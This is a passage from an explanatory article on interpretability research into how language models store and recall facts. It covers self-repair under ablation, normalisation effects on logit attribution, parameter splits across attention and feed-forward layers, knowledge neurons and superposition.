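Here that is 1 × 3.5 + 2 × (−3) = −2.5. The first term comes from magnifying the existing difference. Real divisors change far less than in this example, but small changes matter when D is large. With a difference of 10 logits, a ratio of 1.02 adds back 0.2.

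Removing a component usually lowers the divisor because the component's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so the stream is shorter without it. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the 2% of tokens where the head's score was highest. The divisor fell on every token when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from unrelated text.

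### How large is self-repair?

Self-repair is a component's score minus the drop in the answer's logit when that component is removed. If a head has a score of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues measured it during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 CounterFact prompts, replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and recorded how the scores of all later layers changed. For most layers, the replacement did less damage than the layer's score implied. They had expected at least as much, since replacing a layer's output could also disrupt later layers. At middle depths, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

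Part of this compensation came from other attention layers. After the researchers knocked out attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed much more. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the leading token and now lowered it less. Earlier work had suggested that models learn such backups from dropout, which disables random units during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

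Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair on ordinary text and when they removed only a single head. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original score. They estimated that the changed divisor alone repairs around 30% of a head's score, averaged over the tokens where the head matters most. They capped each token's share between 0% and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication.

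They also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that cancel earlier contributions. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

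Two studies from 2026 control for the divisor. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a well-known task in which GPT-2 Small must complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for the correct name. Removing all three reduced the margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined score of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their original outputs reduced the margin by a further 0.57. With the divisors also frozen, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so most of the repair in this case is a real change in what the heads do.

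*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such components are already active before any damage to the model. The researchers studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved this signal step by step from its normal value to the opposite one. Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. These "counterweights" oppose the signal in the intact model, and weakening the signal reduces their opposition.

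In the true-or-false task, the divisor explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components checked. This is compatible with the estimate of 30%, because swapping a signal between two nearly identical prompts barely changes the length of the stream, whereas removing a head can shorten it. The proportional rule also held for seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 Small's name task. But both of their tasks are narrow, and it is unclear whether the same rule covers the much noisier repair that Rushing and Nanda saw in ordinary text.

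Because of self-repair, a weak knockout effect is poor evidence that a layer was unimportant for recalling a fact. The intact model may have relied on that layer, and other layers may have made up most of the loss when it was knocked out. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation divisors during a knockout, or at least not replacing outputs with zeros. Either step reduces the distortion from normalisation, but later layers can still change their outputs in response to the knockout.

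### Removing layer normalisation

Baroni and colleagues removed the varying divisor from GPT-2. They replaced each standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, which makes the normalisation linear. Replacing them all at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly after each step, with an extra penalty that kept the stream's size similar across tokens.

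The method worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On filtered text, GPT-2 XL's loss was 0.03 higher than that of the best comparison model, and the smaller models' losses were 0.08 to 0.10 higher. Without the filter, a few sequences produced errors so extreme that GPT-2 XL's average loss rose to 130, although the median stayed near 1. Normalisation therefore contributes little on typical text but protects the model from rare failures.

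The researchers used these models to measure the error in direct logit attribution. For each head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the divisor, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's score. In the worked example above, the score is 3 and the actual change is 2.5.

| GPT-2 Small | Average error, as a share of the average actual change |
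|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Further training, normalisation kept | 58% |
| Further training, normalisation removed | 0% |

The zero error is mathematically guaranteed, because a fixed divisor makes the logits an exact sum of the components' contributions. The 49% error is more informative because it shows that the usual approximation can be far off for individual heads. However, exact scores for the altered model are only approximate evidence about the original, because the two have different weights.

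Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of many activation-patching experiments at once. Its errors were about the same with and without normalisation, so they probably come from other non-linear parts of the model.

The altered models were also overconfident. GPT-2 has a few "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward layer that add nearly the same amount to every logit. That alone leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, but the neurons also make the residual stream vector longer, which increases the divisor and shrinks all differences between logits. If the divisor in the worked example rose from 2 to 4, the preference for "Paris" would halve from 3.5 to 1.75. Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it holds the divisor fixed. In GPT-2 Medium, knocking out the three strongest confidence neurons increased the loss, but doing the same in the model without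 normalisation had no effect.

### Models with several streams

These methods assume a single stream to which each sublayer adds one term. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) instead use several streams, which the model reads, writes and mixes with weights that depend on the streams' current contents. Removing one output can therefore change the weights used in later layers. Researchers can recover an exact sum only if they freeze all these weights and the final divisor. For the logit lens, they must also choose which stream, or which combination, to decode.

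In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3, and tested what each stream contributes. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero, kept the mixing matrices from the intact run, and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of that change was reversed. The table gives averages over layers.

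| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Restoring either stream alone repaired more than half of the damage in every pair, which suggests that the streams hold overlapping information. But restoring stream 3 helped considerably more than restoring stream 1, even though the two contain similar representations. Comparing the contents of two streams is therefore not enough to tell how much the model uses each.

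How far the streams specialise may also depend on training. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) converted a text-search model to mHC. Its streams stayed very similar when they all served the same objectives, but diverged in the final layers when different streams had different objectives.

Peng and colleagues could not run a standard test of factual recall, because their model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of CounterFact's 21,919 prompts. They measured changes in its predictions on general text instead, so it is still unknown whether facts in an mHC model are concentrated in particular streams.

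## How are the parameters divided between attention and feed-forward layers?

In most language models the feed-forward layers have at least twice as many weights as the attention layers, and in the largest open models they have nearly all the weights. This makes the feed-forward layers an obvious place to look for stored facts.

### The classic split

A matrix that turns a vector of length m into one of length n has m × n weights. Let d be the width of the residual stream. In the standard design, the heads of an attention layer have a combined width of d, so the query, key, value and output matrices have d² weights each. The hidden layer of the feed-forward layer is 4d wide, so W₁ and W₂ have 4d² weights each. One block therefore has

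attention: 4 · d² = 4d²

feed-forward: 2 · 4d² = 8d²

Attention has one third of a block's 12d² parameters, and the feed-forward layer has two thirds. The number of heads doesn't change this, because adding heads at the same combined width makes each one narrower. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) defines model size as 12d² times the number of blocks.

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 blocks and a width of 12,288:

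attention: 96 · 4 · 12,288² ≈ 58 billion

feed-forward: 96 · 8 · 12,288² ≈ 116 billion

Token and position embeddings add about 0.6 billion parameters, which brings the total close to the published 175 billion. The biases and normalisation weights are vectors, not matrices, so they add only about 13d parameters per block, or 15 million in the whole model. This is less than one parameter in 10,000.

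These proportions are a convention. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that the loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes when the feed-forward width, the depth and the number of heads varied but the number of non-embedding parameters stayed fixed.

### How newer designs shifted the split

The gated feed-forward layers of Llama-style models have a third matrix, which raises the parameter count to 3 · d · w, where w is the hidden width. Setting w to 8d/3 keeps the count at 8d². *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) describes training code that follows this rule, rounding w up to a multiple of 256.

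Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a wider hidden layer than that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a stream width of 4,096 and a hidden-layer width of 14,336, which is 3.5d. The model also uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Meta chose this to speed up inference and save memory, but it also shrinks the attention layer. The model has 32 query heads but eight key-value heads, each 128 wide, so the key and value matrices each produce 1,024 numbers instead of 4,096.

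| Part of one Llama 3.1 8B block | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 million |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 8.4 million |
| Attention layer, total | | 41.9 million (19%) |
| Feed-forward layer | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million (81%) |

With a separate key and value head for every query head, attention would have 28% of the block's parameters. The 405-billion-parameter Llama has a similar split to the 8B model, with 18% of the block's parameters in attention and 82% in the feed-forward layer.

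The 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B have 6.98 billion weights in total. Almost all the model's other weights are in two embedding matrices, one for input and one for output. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each matrix has 128,256 × 4,096 ≈ 525 million weights. This brings the total to the 8.03 billion that *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists.

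Embeddings take up a larger share of small models because the vocabulary does not shrink with the rest of the model. Qwen 2.5 0.5B uses a single embedding matrix for both input and output, but that matrix still has 136 million weights. This is 28% of the model and about three times as many as in all its attention layers combined.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, every expert counts towards the total number of parameters, but only the experts that process a given token count as active. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released in September, has 40 blocks and a width of 5,120. Each block has 384 experts from which a router selects six, plus one shared expert that processes every token. An expert is a gated feed-forward network with a hidden width of 2,304, so the count is

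one expert: 3 · 5,120 · 2,304 ≈ 35.4 million

all experts: 40 · 385 · 35.4 million ≈ 545 billion

experts active per token: 40 · 7 · 35.4 million ≈ 9.9 billion

DeepSeek gives a total of 552 billion parameters, not counting separate lookup tables, so the experts account for about 99% of the total. The model uses 16 billion parameters per token when generating text, about 62% of them in experts. It uses only 8 billion per token when reading a prompt, because most prompt tokens skip the upper half of the blocks.

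OpenAI publishes the complete parameter split for gpt-oss-120b, so we can compare it directly with the older designs. Each token uses four of 128 experts, or one thirty-second of the feed-forward weights. OpenAI's count of active parameters includes the output matrix but not the input embeddings.

| Model | Attention | Feed-forward | Embeddings and output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58.0 billion (33%) | 116.0 billion (66%) | 0.6 billion (0.4%) |
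| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.34 billion (17%) | 5.64 billion (70%) | 1.05 billion (13%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, total | 0.96 billion (1%) | 114.71 billion (98%) | 1.16 billion (1%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, active | 0.96 billion (19%) | 3.58 billion (70%) | 0.58 billion (11%) |

For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses attention and feed-forward weights in nearly the same proportion as Llama 3.1 8B. Its extra experts greatly increase the total number of feed-forward weights but add little computation per token.

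### Does more room mean more facts?

A weight can store only a few bits, so a layer's size limits how much it can hold. If attention and feed-forward weights stored information equally well, the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B could hold about four times as much as its attention layers. But its 1.34 billion attention weights could still store a great many facts, and the parameter count does not show what the weights in either type of layer do.

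*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that a one-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings can store facts in either its attention layer or its feed-forward layer. To store one object for every combination of N subjects and R relations, the model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to N × R.

Larger mixture-of-experts models tend to know more. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, DeepSeek reports scores of 30.1 for V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), 42.3 for V4.1-Flash (552 billion) and 55.2 for V4-Pro (1.6 trillion). In its V4 report, DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size and says it reasons about as well as V4-Pro when it has more tokens to think with. Most of the additional parameters are in experts, which fits the idea that facts are stored there. However, the larger models also have more active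 parameters, and V4.1-Flash had different training data and lookup tables, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts.

### Freezing one type of layer

Controlled experiments on small models can separate the effects of attention and feed-forward layers. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze parts of a transformer at their random starting values and trained the rest. In the memorisation task, a model with two blocks had to learn 262,144 keys, each paired with one of 512 values. The pairing was random, so the model could only memorise it, and guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time. In the retrieval task, the model had to look up one of up to 30 pairs given in the prompt.

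| Version | Trainable weights in the memorisation task | Memorisation accuracy | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 790,400 | 100% | 100% |
| Feed-forward layers frozen | 394,880 | 19% | 100% |
| Query and key matrices frozen | 724,352 | 69% | 97% |
| Attention weights random and the same for every input | 724,736 | 67% | 11% |

Freezing the feed-forward layers ruined memorisation but not retrieval from the prompt. Holding the attention pattern fixed made retrieval collapse, though the model still memorised two thirds of the pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers do most of the memorising, with help from attention.

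The comparison is uneven, though, because freezing the feed-forward layers removed 395,520 weights from training, while freezing the query and key matrices removed only 66,048. Freezing six times as many weights caused only 2.6 times the loss of accuracy, so the query and key weights mattered more per weight. The model with frozen feed-forward layers also memorised about 50,000 pairs, using only its attention layers and embeddings. In another test with larger models, both versions with restricted attention memorised every pair, so trained attention patterns may matter for memorisation mainly when a model is short of capacity.

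### Swapping old weights back in

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, avoided the problem of unequal training by moving trained weights between two versions of the same model. In their main test, they trained a model with one attention layer and one feed-forward network on a set of random 100-bit sequences for 40,000 steps, then on a new set for another 40,000. By then the model had forgotten the first set. They then restored the feed-forward weights from before the switch and kept the newer attention weights. Without further training, the combined model predicted the first set better than chance.

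The old feed-forward weights must therefore have contained information about the old sequences, although accuracy above chance is not full recovery. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the opposite swap, which would have shown how much information the old attention weights contained.

Their other tests suggest that attention learned something more reusable. A simple classifier could tell new sequences apart with more than 80% accuracy using the attention layer's output, compared with well under 50% using the feed-forward output. When the researchers froze attention and trained only the feed-forward network on new sequences, the network learned them better the longer the original model had trained. Models with attention switched off throughout failed to learn the sequences at all.

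Loss was much worse when the feed-forward hidden layers were narrower than the residual stream, but making them wider than the stream brought little improvement. The usual width of four times the stream may therefore be more than this kind of memorisation needs, at least in a one-layer model.

### Removing feed-forward layers altogether

In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues trained language models without feed-forward layers. In their standard block, the feed-forward layer has four times as many parameters as the attention layer, so removing it frees enough for four more attention layers. They compared a 20-layer attention-only model with three standard transformers, training each on 105 billion tokens.

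| Standard transformer | Parameters | How much higher the attention-only model's perplexity was |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of blocks (20) | 87 million | 60% |
| Same training computation (9 blocks) | 43 million | 30% |
| Same number of parameters (4 blocks) | 24 million | 0.5% |

The last figure comes from two pairs of training runs. In a third pair, the attention-only model did better, but the standard model had become unstable near the end of training. So most of the benefit of feed-forward layers in this experiment came from the parameters they added, and giving those parameters to attention layers instead worked almost as well.

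The small remaining difference came from the questions that open each training document, where earlier text gives little help with prediction. The attention-only model's perplexity was about 4% higher on these questions and slightly lower on the reasoning and answers that follow. Ndubuaku and colleagues then predicted a larger overall gap on educational web text, where more of the content has to come from the weights, and found a gap of about 4%, within their predicted range.

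This suggests that feed-forward layers have some advantage in recalling knowledge, but another prediction failed. The gap was expected to be largest on answers to memorisation exercises, yet the attention-only model was slightly ahead on those by the end of training. The models had already seen nearly all of these documents in training, so the result applies to memorised text and not to new questions.

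In standard models, the feed-forward layer's output matrix used more and more independent directions during most of training, whereas the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter. In the attention-only model, which has no feed-forward layers, the attention output matrix showed the same long growth. Ndubuaku and colleagues interpret this as storage moving to attention, although they did not test which matrix held any particular fact. Their models were also too small to score above chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so it remains unknown whether attention layers could replace feed-forward layers equally well in a model that stores many facts.

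## Do feed-forward layers work as key-value memories?

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons. For neuron i, write kᵢ for its key (a row of W₁), bᵢ for its bias and vᵢ for its value (a column of W₂). Then

FFN(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) · vᵢ + b₂

Each neuron adds its value in proportion to its activation, f(kᵢ · x + bᵢ). On this reading, the layer is a key-value memory, which retrieves stored values according to how well their keys match the input.

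Suppose the first entry of x measures how strongly the text mentions "Eiffel", and the second measures whether the current token is "Tower". An earlier attention layer has copied the "Eiffel" information to this position. A ReLU neuron has the key (2, 2) and a bias of −3. Its value vector raises the logit of "Paris" by 1.5 and lowers that of "Rome" by 0.5.

| Text up to this position | x | Match with key, plus bias | Activation | Added to "Paris" over "Rome" |
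|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1) | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blackpool Tower | (0, 1) | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gustave Eiffel | (1, 0) | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

The bias makes the neuron respond only when both words are present. Attention must still carry the result from "Tower" to the end of the prompt.

The formula resembles the one for attention, but a feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed weights, while attention computes its keys and values from the text. The feed-forward layer also has no softmax, so its activations need not sum to one, and hundreds of neurons can be active together. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already pointed out the resemblance.

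The formula alone is weak evidence that a model stores its facts in these layers. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent has a key-value form. Each training step changes the weight matrix by adding the product of an error signal and the layer's input at that step. The trained layer therefore compares a new input with every training input and adds up the matching error signals. The same is true of the matrices inside attention. Whether feed-forward neurons behave like entries in a memory depends on what their keys respond to and what their values contain.

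### What the keys respond to

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. It has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in total. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and searched the training data for the 25 sentence openings that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

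"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" reports at least one pattern for every key examined, and 3.6 per key on average. Between 65% and 80% of the text openings that most strongly activated these keys fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. Patterns of meaning were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one key responded to text about television shows and another to text that ended partway through a time range.

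One key in layer 5 responded mostly to text ending in "press". Some examples were about players who press a button, others were about press conferences, and one ended in "news" instead. The pattern is recognisable, but it mixes a spelling with a topic and doesn't correspond to a fact.

The students saw only the strongest examples, so their labels provide little information about weaker activations. The researchers also did not compare the keys with random directions, whose strongest examples might have looked alike too.

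### What the values add

A value vector has the same width as the residual stream, so multiplying it by the output matrix shows which tokens it favours. Geva and colleagues compared each value's top token with the token that came after the example most strongly activating its key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In later layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, a small minority but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. The early values may still carry information, because the format problem of the logit lens applies here too.

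Matching the next token in a single example is also a narrow test. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) instead looked for a common theme among each value's top 30 tokens. They used the same Wikipedia model and GPT-2 Small, and this time they included random vectors for comparison.

| Vectors decoded | Top tokens that fitted a concept, Wikipedia model | Top tokens that fitted a concept, GPT-2 Small |
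|---|---|---|
| Values of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures for values and whole layers leave out themes made up only of punctuation and very common words. One GPT-2 value favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another favoured "which", "whose" and "whom", both of which are categories of words. A value that favours a list of cities could help with thousands of facts about places, but it could not supply the answer to any of them.

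Geva and colleagues also derived how one neuron changes a prediction. If the neuron's activation is m and its value has a dot product of s with a token's output row, the neuron multiplies that token's unnormalised probability by e^(m·s). Of the two, only m depends on the prompt. The formula leaves out the final normalisation, but the researchers checked that their findings also held with it. Turning up ten chosen values in GPT-2 almost halved the toxicity of its text, so the concepts had a causal effect on the output.

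### How neurons combine

In the Wikipedia model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. Geva and colleagues compared the top token of the layer's output with the top token of each of its 4,096 values. In every layer, the output's top token differed from all of the values' top tokens in at least 68% of cases. When a single value did match, the token was a very common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

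In the invented example below, two neurons are active at the end of the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the numbers show how much each adds to a token's logit. The token with the largest total is not the one that either neuron increases most.

| Neuron responds to | France | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the Eiffel Tower | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "located in the city of" | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
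| Sum | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The tower neuron alone would give "France" and the city neuron alone would give "London", but together they give "Paris". Disabling either neuron changes the answer, but the city neuron contributes the same amounts to every question about a city. Only the tower neuron holds information specific to the Eiffel Tower, and that information is broader than the one fact.

### Knowledge neurons

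Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons tied to individual facts. They used BERT, which fills in blanks and can read the words on both sides, and analysed its neurons at the position of the blank. For the prompt "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___", their attribution score for a neuron with normal activation w is

Attr = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

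Here P(u) is the probability of "Baku" when the researchers set the neuron's activation to u, and P′ is its derivative. They approximated the integral by raising the activation from zero to w in 20 steps. The exact integral equals P(w) − P(0), the fall in the answer's probability from knocking out that neuron alone. The score therefore has the same weakness as other knockouts, since later layers can compensate for the loss.

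For each prompt, the researchers kept neurons that scored at least 0.3 times the maximum. They then kept only those shared by more than half of a fact's paraphrases, to exclude neurons that responded to a particular wording. This left an average of 5.99 "knowledge neurons" per fact across 34 relations with 50 facts each.

| Change to the knowledge neurons | Probability of the correct answer | Probability for an unrelated fact |
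|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | −37.03% | −0.39% |
| Activation doubled | +46.42% | −0.15% |

These are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 31%. The 2022 revision gives smaller averages, a fall of 29% and a rise of 31%.

The researchers selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability, so some fall was expected. The small effect on unrelated facts is more informative, but a harder control would use a similar fact, such as by suppressing the neurons for Baku and checking whether the model still outputs the correct capital of Canada.

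In the published examples, neuron 1122 in layer 10 is listed for both the fact that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan and the fact that the composer Kurt Schwertsik was born in Vienna. The neuron probably responds to something the two facts share, such as a blank that calls for a city.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. Average activation was 0.451 on sentences that contained both the subject and the object, with the object blanked out, and 0.020 on sentences that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. This shows that the neurons also respond to text other than the prompts used to find them. However, the two kinds of sentence also differ in the type of word that belongs in the blank, so a neuron that detects missing place names could produce the same difference.

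### Facts or word patterns?

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to English grammar. Its main test used pairs such as "those horses" and the ungrammatical "that horses". In BERT, the search found two neurons. It identified one for 93% of the noun pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and the other for all pairs with "these" or "those". It identified neither for pairs of the opposite grammatical number.

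Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which were not used to find the neuron. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but tends to come before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

The grammar neurons were as localised as the fact neurons by three measures, and both kinds were in BERT's top layers. Suppressing the grammar neurons shifted probabilities but reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite earlier tests on facts, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer only 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

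The results show that the search is not specific to facts, but a layer can store both facts and grammar. The stronger conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge. A model that has learned only that certain words tend to follow "Eiffel Tower", and completes every paraphrase with "Paris", has stored the fact in the narrow sense used in this research. Niu and colleagues require more. For example, a model that accepts that Rome is the capital of Canada should also accept that the capital of Canada is Rome.

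The neurons' position raises a separate doubt. BERT's top layers are close to its output, so a neuron there may strengthen an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved. Suppressing that neuron would lower the answer's probability even if the fact were stored elsewhere.

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. Suppressing the neurons this version selected removed the target knowledge more effectively than suppressing those selected by an earlier method, but it also did more damage to other knowledge. This result does not resolve the objection about word patterns.

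### Superposition

Facts must share neurons, because BERT has only 36,864 of them (12 layers of 3,072). If each fact needed six neurons of its own, BERT could store about 6,100 facts, fewer than a third of the records in CounterFact, and would have no neurons left for grammar.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature encoded as a pattern of activity across several neurons. A feature is any property of the text that the model represents, such as "mentions a city". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts.

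We can treat the two activations as coordinates in a plane, allowing negative values for simplicity, and give each concept its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. The reading for a concept is the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction. If only "dog" is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes these false readings.

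Superposition fails when several concepts are active together. Suppose the direction for "apple" lies between those for "dog" and "heart", and only "dog" and "heart" are active. Each of them has a reading of 0.19, but the inactive "apple" has a reading of 0.62. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for features that rarely occur together. Most facts meet this condition, since few texts involve, for example, both the Eiffel Tower and the capital of Azerbaijan.

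A single neuron in a feed-forward layer responds to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Disabling one would slightly weaken the model's recall of many facts and might not erase any of them.

Many researchers therefore switched from analysing individual neurons to using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents each of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few of those features. Ideally, each feature has one meaning, even where individual neurons have several.

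### Are neurons interpretable after all?

Recent comparisons have been more favourable to neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by treating the feed-forward layer's own neurons as features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide, and built a method that traces a model's behaviour through individual neurons.

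Both results suggest that the extra network may be unnecessary for many purposes. They do not refute superposition, because a tie with sparse autoencoders could also mean that neither method separates the model's features well.

On 15 October 2026, the AI company Goodfire published Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which makes the bolder claim that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had helped to establish the original interpretation, but now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

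The essay's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out to related ones during training. The final set of patterns looks arbitrary unless one has seen how it developed. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit counts the "poles" of neurons, apparently because a neuron in this type of model can activate positively or negatively, and each sign can have its own meaning. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata notes that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

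A 2023 audit, which Cammarata started while at OpenAI, had found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, so the jump to 90% reflects a change of model as well as method. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points, so most of the increase must come from better tools or a looser standard, and the two are hard to separate.

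Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports a further worry, that researchers can understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

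The disagreement is partly about what counts as a single meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. These could be called one theme or several topics. For factual recall, the label matters less than the effect of the weak activations, because a prediction can depend on the sum of many small contributions.

### What a fact-storing neuron would have to do

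A clear label usually describes a neuron's key, the text that activates it. For the neuron to store a fact, its value must also favour the right object. The Titanic neuron evidently responds to a subject, but we can't infer from its label whether it helps to supply the year 1912. That depends on what the neuron adds to the residual stream and how later layers use it.

Many interpretable neurons have nothing to do with facts in this sense. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes Cammarata describing a neuron for the feeling of being proved right when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata says that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common found. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Cammarata has also come to think of neurons as control flow. On that view, a neuron's main role is often to let some information through and block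 the rest, rather than to store a fact.

A fact can also be stored without any single neuron having a clear meaning. If 200 neurons each add 0.03 logits to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", the total lead is 6 logits, which makes "Paris" about 400 times as probable as "Rome". Removing any one of these neurons would lower the lead by only 0.5%. Rank-one editing, the method Meng and colleagues use to rewrite facts, therefore changes a whole output matrix instead of selecting single neurons.

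In models such as GPT-2, the attention mask also limits what a neuron can respond to. A neuron at "Tower" cannot respond to the question that follows, so it can add "Paris" only as one of several associations with the tower, such as "iron" or "1889". A neuron at the final "of" can respond to both the subject and the relation, but it depends on the information that attention has moved to that position.

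A convincing test would therefore have to change a neuron's value and then test the model on CounterFact's paraphrases and neighbourhood prompts, and on questions about the tower's other properties. Dai and colleagues' suppression test covers paraphrases, but checking unrelated facts is a much weaker test than asking about the tower's other properties or the Louvre.

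## How many facts can the weights hold?

Researchers can measure how much a whole model has learned even when its individual neurons are hard to interpret. They train the model from scratch on invented facts it cannot guess, then check how much of the information it can reproduce.

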